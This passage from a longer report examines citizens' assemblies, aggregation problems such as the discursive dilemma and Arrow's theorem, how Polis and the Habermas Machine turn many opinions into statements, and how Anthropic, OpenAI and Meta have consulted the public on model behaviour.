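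Publishing the briefing material and speaker list would let outsiders judge how balanced they were. Members should also be able to call their own witnesses, who in Snohomish might have included the county's IT staff.

### Confident speakers and quiet members

Some members talk much more than others. Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker (2012) recorded discussions in groups of five with different numbers of men and women. In most of the mixed groups, women spoke for less than three-quarters as long as men. When women were in the minority, the gap was smaller if the group had to decide unanimously instead of by majority, presumably because the men could not ignore them.

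Speaking time is only an indirect measure of influence. Robert Luskin, Gaurav Sood and colleagues (2022) tried to measure it more directly in *Deliberative Distortions?*. They checked 2,601 combinations of a small group and an issue, from 21 Deliberative Polls, to see whether opinion had moved towards the views that men, richer people and better-educated people held at the start. They found no consistent movement towards those views or towards extremes. Fishkin was one of the researchers, so he was partly assessing his own method, but the number of cases is large. The result may not apply to citizens' assemblies, whose members write a text together, because a confident writer can shape a recommendation even if everyone votes in private.

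Facilitators try to prevent this. In Snohomish County, members wrote down their ideas and shared them with one other person before speaking in a larger group. But these methods do not work for everyone. One member of the Belgian panel agreed with the content but abstained in the final vote because he felt he had hardly been able to take part in the debate.

### What it costs

France's climate convention of 2019–20 cost more than €5 million, or over €33,000 for each of its 150 members. A national opinion poll usually costs a small fraction of that. Smaller panels are much cheaper, and payments to members are a minor part of the total. Payments of $500 to each of the 29 people who finished the Snohomish County assembly come to $14,500. Five foundations financed that assembly, so the county didn't have to pay for it, but the process depended on donors.

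Whether an assembly is worth the money depends on the decision. A poll is enough to find out whether people think AI is developing too fast. An assembly makes more sense if officials face a real trade-off, are undecided and are ready to act on the answer. If officials have already decided, even a cheap assembly wastes its members' time.

### Uptake in Ireland and France

Ireland has the best-known record of acting on these panels' recommendations. Its Constitutional Convention of 2012–14 had 66 randomly selected citizens, 33 politicians and a chair. It recommended allowing same-sex marriage, and 62% of voters agreed in a 2015 referendum. A citizens' assembly of 99 people and a chair then considered abortion, which the constitution banned in almost all circumstances. In 2017, 64% of its members voted to allow abortion for any reason. A parliamentary committee examined the assembly's recommendations,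 and in 2018 two-thirds of voters chose to remove the ban.

Both reforms probably already had considerable public support, so the assemblies may have done more to persuade politicians to hold the votes than to change the public's mind. Other Irish recommendations failed. The government never held a referendum on the convention's proposal to lower the voting age to 16. On the day in 2015 that same-sex marriage passed, 73% of voters rejected a lower minimum age for presidents, a change the convention had also supported. In 2024 voters rejected two amendments on family and care that came from a later assembly on gender equality, although the government had changed the assembly's wording.

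France's convention had a much broader task. President Emmanuel Macron asked its 150 members how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% by 2030, compared with 1990, in a spirit of social justice. He promised to pass their proposals on "without filter" to parliament, a referendum or the ministries. They made 149 proposals, and he rejected three immediately. The government then weakened or postponed many more, including in its 2021 climate law. When the members met again to assess the government's response, they gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10. The news site Reporterre counted about a tenth of the proposals as adopted unchanged. The government claimed a far higher figure, which included proposals it had adopted in part.

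The difference owes much to what happened after each assembly finished. The Irish constitution can change only by referendum, so the abortion assembly's central recommendation went to voters as a single question. The referendum also gave everyone outside the assembly a vote, which partly answers the philosopher Cristina Lafont's objection that minipublics expect the many to defer to the few. In France, each of the 149 proposals had its own organised opponents, and ministers could take the proposals one at a time and drop the awkward ones without rejecting the convention as a whole. Macron's promise made the disappointment worse, because no law bound him to keep it.

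Snohomish County's position is closer to France's. Its council received 35 recommendations but doesn't have to adopt any of them, and no referendum is planned. If the council gives reasons for its decisions, as The Herald told readers to expect, residents will at least see which recommendations it rejected and why.

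## How many answers are turned into one statement

Snohomish County's assembly would have passed more recommendations if its organisers had required a simple majority instead of 80%. Any rule for combining answers partly determines what a group is found to want. The choice matters even more when a commissioner wants to turn thousands of people's answers into a single statement, as online platforms and language models can now do.

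### Majorities that contradict each other

Suppose three equal groups of citizens judge a plan to license the most powerful AI models. They all agree that the plan is worth adopting only if the models pose a serious risk and licensing would reduce it.

| | Is the risk serious? | Would the rule work? | Do you support the rule? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Group 2 | Yes | No | No |
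| Group 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Share answering yes | Two-thirds | Two-thirds | One-third |

Each person's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers contradict each other. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Two commissioners could report the answers accurately and still reach opposite conclusions. One could ask only about the reasons, find a two-thirds majority for each, and conclude that the public backs the rule. The other could ask only about the rule and report that two-thirds oppose it.

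Rules other than majority voting have this problem too. In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no rule can guarantee consistent results if it treats everyone equally and settles each question in the same way, from the answers to that question alone. Requiring a large majority helps in simple cases. If at least 80% of people accept each of three statements, at least 40% must accept all three, so the statements can't contradict one another unless those people contradict themselves. But many questions then end without a decision.

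For a law, the direct vote on the rule seems the better evidence of a mandate, since following the answers about reasons would impose a rule that most people oppose. Those answers are still useful to a legislator. In this example, they show that Group 2 might change its mind given evidence that licensing works, while Group 3 would need evidence about the risk.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

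Rankings can conflict too. Suppose the options are a short pause in AI development, permanent licensing and no new rules, and three equal groups rank them as follows:

- Group 1 prefers a pause, then licensing, then no new rules.
- Group 2 prefers licensing, then no new rules, then a pause.
- Group 3 prefers no new rules, then a pause, then licensing.

Two-thirds prefer a pause to licensing, two-thirds prefer licensing to no new rules, and two-thirds prefer no new rules to a pause. Whichever option wins, a majority would rather have a different one. If the group votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, whoever sets the order of the votes can make any of the three win.

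In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no ranking rule fully avoids such trouble. He set three modest conditions. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group should rank it higher. The group's order of two options should depend only on how people order those two. No single person's ranking should always become the group's. With three or more options, no rule can meet all three conditions and also produce a complete, consistent ranking from every possible set of individual rankings.

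Groups can still have a clear preference. In the British copyright consultation, 81% of respondents chose the same option, and an option that most people put first will beat each of the others in a direct vote. Cycles also can't arise if everyone places the options on the same scale from strict to lenient and prefers those closer to their own favourite. The theorem matters most when opinion splits several ways. Whoever reports the result then can't claim that it follows from the answers alone, because another reasonable rule might have produced a different winner.

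### How Polis scores a statement

Polis is an open-source platform designed to find statements that people with different views can accept. It is best known for a Taiwanese consultation on regulating Uber. Participants see short statements one at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can also submit statements for others to vote on. Anthropic used Polis in its 2023 exercise with the Collective Intelligence Project.

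The software places people who vote alike near each other on a two-dimensional map and divides them into opinion groups. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* describes how it then scores each statement. For each group, the software divides the number of agreements plus one by the number of votes plus two, which stops a handful of early votes from producing an extreme figure. It then multiplies the groups' figures together to get the statement's score.

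Suppose Group A has 100 members, Group B has 20, and everyone votes on two statements.

| | Agree in Group A | Agree in Group B | Agree overall | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statement 1 | 90 of 100 | 10 of 20 | 83% | 91/102 × 11/22 = 0.45 |
| Statement 2 | 70 of 100 | 14 of 20 | 70% | 71/102 × 15/22 = 0.47 |

Statement 1 has 16 more supporters, but Statement 2 ranks higher because the rule favours statements with broad support in every group. The project presents this rule as a protection against the tyranny of the majority. Members of the larger group lose influence under it. For Statement 1, one more agreement in Group B would raise the score about eight times as much as one more in Group A.

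A small group can also block a statement. If everyone in Group A agreed and everyone in Group B disagreed, the score would be about 0.05. A statement that half of each group agreed with would score 0.25, although it had 40 fewer supporters. This scoring protects a minority from a rule that would harm it, but it also lets a minority block a rule that would end an unfair advantage. Only minorities that the software identifies as a group have this veto, so people who share a serious concern but are spread evenly across both groups do not.

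In *The Structure of Bridging*, Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) found that multiplying percentages has the odd result of scoring a statement highest when its supporters are split equally between the groups, rather than when equal percentages of each group agree. They consider groups of 70 and 30 people and a statement with 60 supporters, leaving out the small adjustment for early votes. If 60% of each group agree, the score is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. If 30 people in each group agree, the score rises to 3/7 × 1, or 0.43, even though most of the larger group now disagrees.

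Remesh, another online platform, scores a statement by its lowest approval rate in any group. It would give those two cases 0.60 and 0.43, the opposite order from Polis. Blair and colleagues propose a method that relies less on a single division into groups. It measures how well a statement bridges the supporters and opponents of every other statement, then averages the results. In their tests, its rankings were more stable than Polis's when many votes were missing.

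### Who draws the groups

The score depends on where the software draws the line between groups, as The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges. If the same 120 people, with the same votes, were divided into two groups of 60, with supporters of each statement spread evenly between them, Statement 1 would win by 0.68 to 0.48.

Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, examined 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 participants each. Polis sorts participants into two to five groups, so it divides them even when they largely agree. It also builds each grouping on the previous one as votes arrive. When Gelauff regrouped the participants using only the final votes, he got the same number of groups in only 70 of the 112 conversations he could check. He doesn't claim that his groupings are better, but the mismatch is a reason not to report "the public has two camps" as a discovery.

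Most participants also judge only some of the statements. The median conversation had 128 statements, but the median number of votes per participant was about 33. Polis fills in the missing votes with each statement's average before it sorts participants into groups. Its usual formula for choosing the next statement to show gives more weight to those that people have agreed with. After ten votes, a statement with ten agreements is 121 times as likely to be shown next as an otherwise similar one with ten disagreements. A statement that is unpopular early on could therefore be shown to few more people, even if it might have won support later.

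Organisers also have a lot of influence. They wrote a median of 23 opening statements, and about half of the organisers whose policy is known reviewed new statements before anyone else could see them. Participants aren't told whether the organiser accepted their statements. Participants disagreed in 29% of votes on organisers' opening statements and 17% of votes on participants' statements, which suggests organisers didn't simply fill the conversation with statements everyone would accept.

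Polis can still show that people who disagree about most of a subject agree on part of it, which a single percentage would hide. But organisers can choose other ways to summarise the votes, and participants may prefer them. Gelauff cites a randomised trial with a nationally representative sample in which people felt better represented by a summary based on a voting-theory method than by Polis's summary. Organisers could publish the votes, regroup them in several ways and report only the points of agreement that appear in every grouping.

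### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

Polis can only rank statements that someone has written. A language model can write new ones. The best-tested system of this kind is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that agreement can emerge when people reason together under fair conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 adults in the UK, usually in groups of five. The process for each question took about 15 minutes:

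1. **Opinions.** Participants privately wrote a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. **Drafting.** A language model used the paragraphs to write many possible group statements.
3. **Predicted ranking.** A second model predicted how each participant would rank the drafts. A voting rule combined the predictions and picked the drafts to show the group.
4. **Real ranking.** Participants ranked those drafts themselves, and the same voting rule chose a winner.
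5. **Critique and revision.** Participants privately wrote what was wrong with the winner. The system used their criticisms to write new drafts, and the group ranked again.

The predicted ranking is a simulated election, and it shares some weaknesses with the simulated respondents that pollsters have tried. Unlike them, it only narrows down the candidate statements before real people vote. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) credits the predicted ranking with most of the system's success at producing statements that people endorsed.

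The voting rule prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, but like every ranking rule, it can't meet all of Arrow's conditions. Adding a third draft can change the order of the other two. An earlier version of the system compared how strongly people liked each draft instead of using rankings. That requires assuming that one person's strong liking equals another's, and it rewards people who exaggerate.

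### What the experiments found

To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly made one member of each the mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The other members chose the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The AI's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, but people still endorsed the AI's more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

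This is a modest lead over amateurs, and the comparison left out the critique stage. The result doesn't show that the system would beat a professional mediator who could talk to the group. The more practical advantage is speed. The system wrote a statement in seconds, while the human mediators needed several minutes.

The critiques improved the statements. Participants preferred the revised version to the original about two-thirds of the time. They might have favoured any version that came after more work, so the researchers ran another experiment in which some of the new drafts ignored the critiques. People ranked the drafts that used the critiques higher.

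Discussion through the system also brought groups closer to agreement. The larger side's lead on a question grew by about eight percentage points, roughly as if four people in 100 had switched to that side. It didn't grow in groups that only read and rated each other's opinions. But groups converged similarly in rounds where a human mediator's statement won, so having a good statement may matter more than whether AI wrote it.

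The researchers repeated the exercise in three one-hour online sessions with 200 people whom the Sortition Foundation had recruited to resemble the UK population. The results were similar. For example, the share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. Tessler and colleagues call this a virtual citizens' assembly, but it had no expert evidence or fact-finding, and participants never spoke to one another. The system doesn't check facts either, so it may produce a well-written statement of a false belief that the group already held.

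### Whether minority views survive

The same experiments provide the clearest evidence that an AI mediator can take account of a minority. The researchers converted opinions and group statements into numbers to measure where each text lay between the two sides of a question. On average, 29% of a group held the minority position. The first statements lay 29% of the way from the majority's position towards the minority's, and the statements revised after critiques lay 36% of the way. The critiques therefore gave the minority more than proportional influence over the text.

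That measure is rough, because the numbers explained only about 41% of the variation in people's own ratings of their positions. Outside judges saw no clear difference between human and AI statements in whether they included the minority view. Participants were also somewhat more likely to move towards the majority than away from it. Still, the results suggest that AI mediation doesn't have to silence dissent.

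Large groups are a harder test. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) gave language models 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes life. Every model represented people who considered themselves in the minority less well than it represented everyone else. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) supports using such tools but acknowledges this problem, and adds that the order in which a model reads the contributions can affect the summary.

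These findings don't contradict the earlier ones, because the Habermas Machine handled about five opinions at a time and let people object to the draft. If a summary of 1,000 opinions omits someone's point, nobody may notice, and even a rare omission can have serious consequences. An open consultation is worth holding because it can bring in an unusual idea, or a warning from the few people whom a policy would badly harm. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, worry that models capture what many people repeat but miss these contributions.

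In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that seeking approval from a very large group could produce short, bland statements. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the clusters. People could check their own table's statement, which is an advantage. But if two people at every table held the same view, it could drop out of all 100 statements in the first round, even though 200 people held it.

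Another solution is to produce several statements instead of one. Lazar and Manuali describe Generative Social Choice, a system that aims to give every sufficiently large group with a shared view a statement that represents it. If 100 people were to get five statements, 20 people who agreed could expect one of the statements to represent them. This works like proportional representation in a parliament, and it would give a legislator a more accurate picture of a divided public.

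There is also some evidence in AI's favour. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) used AI agents to simulate members of six Swiss parties discussing 12 proposals put to popular votes. The resulting short statements generally covered more of the views within each party than the party's own press release did. But the views belonged to simulated politicians, and parties usually write press releases to look united.

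A fair test compares an AI tool with the people who would otherwise analyze the same comments. Human analysts also miss things, and the experts in the British government's test of its sorting program often disagreed about a response's theme. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) proposes barring AI tools from public use unless independent tests show that they preserve rare and dissenting views about as well as people do. That seems reasonable, though a model used by many governments should probably have to do better than people, because it could repeat the same bias in all of them.

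### Agreement that may hide a dispute

Lazar and Manuali raise a different doubt, that statements nearly everyone endorses may be vague enough to hide disagreement. A group could unanimously support "proportionate oversight of powerful AI" while its members disagreed about whether that included licensing. But outside judges found the Habermas Machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human-written ones, which is evidence against this concern in small groups. A stricter test would be to ask everyone who endorsed a statement what it implied for a particular bill.

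Others question whether agreement should be the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by the critic Volpe that Habermas himself did not think discussion should be organised to produce consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that people may endorse a statement as a fair account of where the group stands, including its disagreements. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that someone could instruct the system to describe the points of disagreement instead. A commissioner who wants to know whether the public is divided should give it that instruction, because a system built to maximise endorsement is a poor way to find out.

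Lazar and Manuali's most serious objection is that people who lose have less reason to accept a result written by a language model. Anyone can recount a majority vote, but nobody can fully check why a model wrote one sentence rather than another, or rule out that someone manipulated it. The Habermas Machine partly meets this objection because participants rank the final drafts under a known rule, but they can't choose a draft that the models never showed them. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues suggest letting participants see and correct the system's predictions about them, which would help with the ranking but not the drafting.

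### Making a lost vote easier to accept

AI can also be used to explain a decision to the people who opposed it. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 181 Americans on three proposals about work, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour. About half first spent 45 minutes telling an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. Separately, about half saw a display of other participants' predicted positions and could listen to recordings of them describing their experiences. Everyone then learned that the decision had gone against them.

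People who saw the display trusted the decisions more and felt they understood them better. Without the interview, each effect was about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is large for an experiment of this kind. The effect on willingness to comply was about half as large and less certain, and support for the policies didn't measurably change. People accepted a decision more readily without coming to like it, which is close to what legitimacy requires.

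The benefit was much smaller for people who had given an interview, whose trust rose by only about 0.2 standard deviations with the display. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants felt more invested and so took the loss harder. If so, the benefit might be smaller in a real consultation than the headline result implies, because participants would usually have contributed something.

The researchers also staged the decisions by choosing which profiles each person saw, so that the majority appeared to disagree with that person. This was a sensible way to study losing, but it means that people's trust rose in a process whose outcome was fixed in advance. A commissioner could use the same display to make an unfair decision feel fair, so outsiders still need to be able to check how a decision was made, even when participants see it as legitimate.

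### Help with deciding, or a substitute for it

In 2026, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) asked 1,103 people in 69 countries what role they wanted AI to have in community decisions. About half (49.7%) preferred an AI that helped them understand the issues but left the decision to them, and 3.7% wanted an AI to decide for them. Only 8.4% wanted another person to decide for them, so people were partly objecting to handing over the decision at all. Although 38% said AI should look for common ground whenever that might be useful, only 13.5% would base new rules on the common ground it found.

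CIP recruited participants online through Prolific and doesn't present the sample as representative of any country. Two-thirds of the participants were under 35. They are probably more comfortable with AI than the general public, so their support for AI assistance may be higher than the public's. Their reluctance to let AI decide is more convincing because they use technology readily.

Some researchers are nevertheless building systems that would take over more of the work. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, because even the fastest mediator needs participants to read, write and come back. This does limit the size of a discussion. But only 9.5% of the people CIP asked were comfortable sending an AI to a meeting instead of going themselves, and anyone who sends one misses the chance to change their own mind.

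## When AI companies ask the public how models should behave

Public opinion can shape a chatbot's behaviour most directly when an AI company runs the consultation, because the company can write the answers straight into the document it trains its models on. A government that consults the public still has to turn the answers into a rule and get companies to follow it. But when a company runs the consultation, it also controls every step, from choosing the participants to deciding which of their views to act on.

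### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the public to help pick rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result. Anthropic was already training Claude on a constitution that its employees had compiled. During this training, a grading model compares two answers to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle in the constitution. Many such choices shape the final model, so different principles should produce different behaviour.

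*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that a survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and geography, but not race. Participants also had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family and read news about it. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) explains that people in a pilot without this filter were confused and wrote off-topic statements. The filter made the task workable, but it excluded people who had paid little attention to AI. Only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023, and presumably fewer would have passed the filter.

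Participants used the Polis platform to vote on short statements, and after 30 votes they could add their own. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

Most of those statements were not used to train the model. The Collective Intelligence Project removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything it judged irrelevant or technically infeasible, which left 275. One removed statement would have kept AI away from people with a criminal record. The team then ranked the rest by Polis's score, which multiplies the levels of agreement in each opinion group, and took the highest-ranked ones until it had 95 separate ideas. It chose 95 because Anthropic's own constitution contained that many, and a document of similar length seemed more likely to work in training.

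The cut-off score was about 0.72. Polis had found two opinion groups, so a statement needed roughly 85% agreement in both (0.85 × 0.85), or more in one to make up for less in the other. This excluded statements the groups disagreed on, including one that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare. The finished constitution therefore gave the model no public guidance on conflicts between individual and collective interests, where a developer arguably needs it most.

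Staff merged similar statements and rewrote them in the form the training required. For example, three statements about racism and discrimination became one principle beginning "Choose the response that least encourages racism or sexism". Anthropic estimated that the public constitution shared about half of its concepts and values with the in-house one. The public version put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and access for disabled people, and it more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid. The overlap doesn't measure public approval of Anthropic's constitution, because participants never voted on it as a whole and may not have thought of some of its principles.

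The team then trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. The models scored equally well on language and math tests, and people who talked to them found them equally helpful and harmless. The publicly sourced model was less biased on all nine social dimensions of a standard stereotype test, especially disability and physical appearance. Anthropic calls this difference clear but small. Both models' answers to political survey questions were closer to liberals' answers than to conservatives', so the public's emphasis on impartiality did not remove that lean.

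The tests may understate the effect the public's rules could have. Anthropic trained both models on the same set of prompts, which it later called a likely mistake, because some of the public's principles may have been irrelevant to those prompts. The researchers also had no direct measure of how faithfully a model followed its constitution.

These were research models. In 2024, Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution, but it did not replace that constitution with the public's.

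### Meta's forums and OpenAI's grants

Meta had run a larger forum a year earlier, in 2022, on bullying and harassment in virtual reality. Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries discussed the subject in small online groups, as Landemore recounts. Meta's partners were Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. Two more forums, in 2023 and 2024, covered generative AI, including what chatbots should disclose to users and how long companies should keep data.

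The two forums on AI followed the format of a Deliberative Poll. In *Let the Public Govern AI* (2025), Siu, the Stanford lab's associate director, counts 1,500 participants from six countries across both forums, while Landemore puts each at more than 1,000. According to Siu, a recurring view was that many uses of chatbots are acceptable as long as people are properly informed.

That is a more considered judgement than a quick poll would give, but it is general enough to fit many different policies. Siu, who argues for more forums, also gives a reason to doubt how much Meta's forums changed its practices. After Meta had held two on this subject, she cited recent reporting on its internal AI guidelines as a reminder that small groups often set such rules in private.

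OpenAI first funded others to develop methods. Its 2023 programme, Democratic Inputs to AI, paid ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to build prototypes for gathering public views. Landemore, who advised the programme, thinks it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could have supported. OpenAI later ran pilot studies with about 1,000 people, which informed some of the changes announced in its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). The study it published in August 2025 was its first attempt at the whole process, from collecting people's preferences to drafting new wording.

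### How OpenAI drafted changes from people's rankings

In the August 2025 study, about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked chatbot answers instead of reviewing the Model Spec itself. The prompts came from twelve parts of the Spec that leave room for opinion, such as fairness, political manipulation and erotica (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, *CoVal*, 2026). In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Language models wrote the answers to represent different views of the ideal response.

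Participants ranked four answers to each prompt and could explain their choices in their native language. They then rated six ready-made criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10, and could add their own. Nobody else saw the criteria a participant added, so nobody else could support them, whereas on Polis one person's idea can win support from hundreds of others.

A version of GPT-5 ranked the same answers according to the Spec and agreed with people about 80% of the time. OpenAI found particularly high agreement on honesty, fairness, objectivity and admitting uncertainty.

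The company then tried two ways of turning the disagreements into new text:

- **Automated drafting.** A model looked for patterns in the disagreements and proposed changes to the Spec. The company tested each change by having the ranking model apply the new wording, and kept those that brought its rankings closer to people's.
- **Human drafting.** A researcher read through the responses and proposed changes. A model then judged whether participants' written reasons supported each one.

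The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, for example that participants would value a model that picks up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. But the automated method can process hundreds of thousands of rankings, which is more than one researcher can read. Its test shows only whether new wording changes one model's interpretation.

### Why 80% agreement is not 80% approval

The 80% measures only how well people's rankings matched one model's, not the share of people who approve of the Spec.

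If OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair, as Hitzig and colleagues did in a follow-up, the ranking model could agree with a participant on more than 80% of pairs and still disagree about which answer the chatbot should give. Suppose the model ranks four answers A, B, C, D, and the participant ranks them B, A, C, D. They differ only on the order of A and B, so they agree on five of the six pairs, or 83%. Two random rankings would agree on half of the pairs on average, so 80% is also less impressive than it sounds.

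The figure also depends on how different the answers are. Nearly everyone will rank an appalling answer last, which raises agreement regardless of what is in the Spec. In the follow-up, 982 people ranked the original participants' favourite answer to a prompt alongside two rewritten versions of it. Hitzig and colleagues tried to predict people's choices by scoring the answers on criteria that participants had rated and written, but the higher-scoring answer won only a little over 60% of the time. These criteria probably predicted individual choices so poorly because the answers were so similar.

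An average can also hide serious disagreement. If people and the model agreed 90% of the time on two-thirds of the comparisons and 60% of the time on the rest, the overall figure would be 80%. On the other hand, OpenAI deliberately chose contentious prompts, so agreement on everyday requests might well be higher.

Even perfect agreement on the answers would not show that people approve of the rules. Two people can prefer the same answer for opposite reasons, and someone can like every answer but think a company shouldn't write the rules. To measure approval, OpenAI would have had to show people the wording of a rule, explain what it permits and forbids, and ask whether they accept it.

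### What OpenAI adopted and what it refused

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the study, sets out three of the proposals and what became of them.

| Proposal | Decision | OpenAI's reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State that the model may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic, politician or party | Adopted | It clarified what the Spec already allowed |
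| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted | It could enable political targeting of individuals on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | The company supported the idea but wanted more research and safeguards first |

The adopted wording appears in the Model Spec that OpenAI (2025) released in October. The company had updated the document on 12 September, and its *Model Release Notes* credit the exercise with several other improvements without describing them. The October version still barred models from producing political messages designed to manipulate a particular person or group, or erotica outside contexts such as art or science.

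OpenAI distinguishes between clarifications, which fit the Spec's existing principles, and changes to those principles. It also says that public input is less likely to change rules that have more authority. The ban on targeted political manipulation has the highest authority, so neither users nor the businesses that build on OpenAI's models can override it. Participants therefore had the most influence where they already agreed with the company, and the least over the rules that users can't override.

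The refusal is still defensible. A participant looking at one tailored political message may see nothing wrong with it, and the danger appears only when someone sends a million of them. OpenAI says its review considered such risks, which its data could not show. It also says that more consequential changes would need further deliberation and expert advice. But participants might have changed their minds if OpenAI had told them about the risk. It could have shown them the draft and the objection and asked them to choose again. OpenAI acknowledges that it never took the final proposals back to them.

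OpenAI lists other limitations too. The sample was small compared with the world's population, and the answers predated a change in how the company trains its models to handle risky requests, so some were out of date. OpenAI also recognises that the process may not seem legitimate, because its many automated parts are hard for people to interpret.

### Publishing the public's reasons

In January 2026 OpenAI released the roughly 15,000 criteria that participants had rated and written for 986 prompts. Anyone can now look up what participants wanted from a given answer and dispute how the company interpreted it.

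Hitzig and colleagues published the criteria in two versions. The full version includes criteria that contradict each other. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the model should leave out moral or religious commentary, and another is that it should include the Islamic context. The shorter version has at most four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt, and includes neither of these for the Senegal prompt. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects the biases of the dominant views among participants. Like Anthropic's public constitution, it is easier to use partly because it leaves out the participants' disagreements.

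The data also allows another comparison between OpenAI's models and the crowd. GPT-5 and related models generally satisfied two of the four criteria in the shorter version. "People agree with our rules 80% of the time" and "our models do half of what people ask" sound like opposite findings, but both come from the same participants. Neither figure is a simple grade, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that a higher score isn't always better, since some of the criteria may conflict with principles such as safety or intellectual freedom.

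### Anthropic's interviews and its new constitution

For its next large exercise, in 2025, Anthropic had an AI interviewer ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for, rather than what rules it should follow. According to Landemore, the interviews took one week.

An interview lets people raise subjects that a questionnaire leaves out, which partly addresses Bourdieu's complaint about who chooses the questions. But all the participants were Claude users, so their large number does not make the sample representative. The interviews are better evidence of the range of things users want than of how common each wish is among the public.

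In January 2026 Anthropic published its new constitution for Claude. Landemore argues that the company had already shown it could draft principles with the public and interview people on a huge scale, yet it opened the drafting to neither the public nor its users. Anthropic had itself described this problem in a 2023 policy memo. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* says that a small number of developers set the values of AI models and that the public has little opportunity to contribute. Landemore wants the company to open the next revision to the people it affects.

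The 2023 method suits a list of short, separate principles, but the new constitution is a long document that explains its reasoning. A text assembled from the most popular sentences would probably contradict itself. Anthropic could instead ask the public about particular conflicts that the document has to resolve, such as when Claude should refuse a user for the sake of someone else, and leave the drafting to its staff. It could also publish its reasons when it rejects the majority's view.

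### A forum shared by several companies

In 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab announced a forum on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user, such as making purchases. Participating companies included Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. In September, Siu wrote that the forum would start that autumn and was meant to show companies what users want from agents and help them develop common standards.

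A shared forum could help companies adopt rules that would be risky to adopt alone. Suppose the public wants agents to ask for confirmation before every purchase. A company that adopts this rule by itself may lose customers to a more convenient rival, but several companies that have heard the same answer from the public can adopt it together. They would still have to agree on the questions beforehand, and each could ignore the answers. Siu, who helps run these forums and has an interest in their success, thinks voluntary experiments are not enough and wants policymakers to give companies incentives to hold forums.

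### What the companies can offer

The most obvious argument for letting companies run these exercises is their reach. By June 2026 ChatGPT had more than a billion monthly users, and Meta AI and Google's Gemini had similar numbers. Landemore, one of the companies' sharper critics, thinks only they could hold a global consultation quickly enough, because no government or international body has ever been in two-way contact with so many people at once. So far the companies have used little of this reach to decide how their models should behave. OpenAI's 2025 study had about one participant for every million people who now use ChatGPT each month.

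Companies can also act fast. OpenAI published its study on 27 August 2025 and updated the Spec 16 days later. The British government took about 15 months from opening its copyright consultation to announcing that it would not change the law for now. Acting fast is easier when the same organisation asks the question and makes the decision, and when the change is a clarification.

The strongest argument for AI companies asking the public is that they can build the result into a model. Anthropic's 2023 experiment showed that this is possible and that the model need not become less capable. It also showed how much outsiders would depend on the developer, since Anthropic's team doubted that it could have trained its models without working very closely with the people who invented the method. Rewording a company's guidelines does not by itself change a model's behaviour, and OpenAI says in its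 Model Spec that its models do not yet fully reflect the document.

### What the critics object to

Critics object first to the companies' choice of questions. The exercises on AI asked how chatbots and agents should behave, or what people hope to get from them. None asked whether a company should build a more powerful model, or how quickly. A company can fairly say that it consults people on the decisions it is willing to share, but it cannot cite their answers as support for its wider plans, because participants had no chance to object to those plans.

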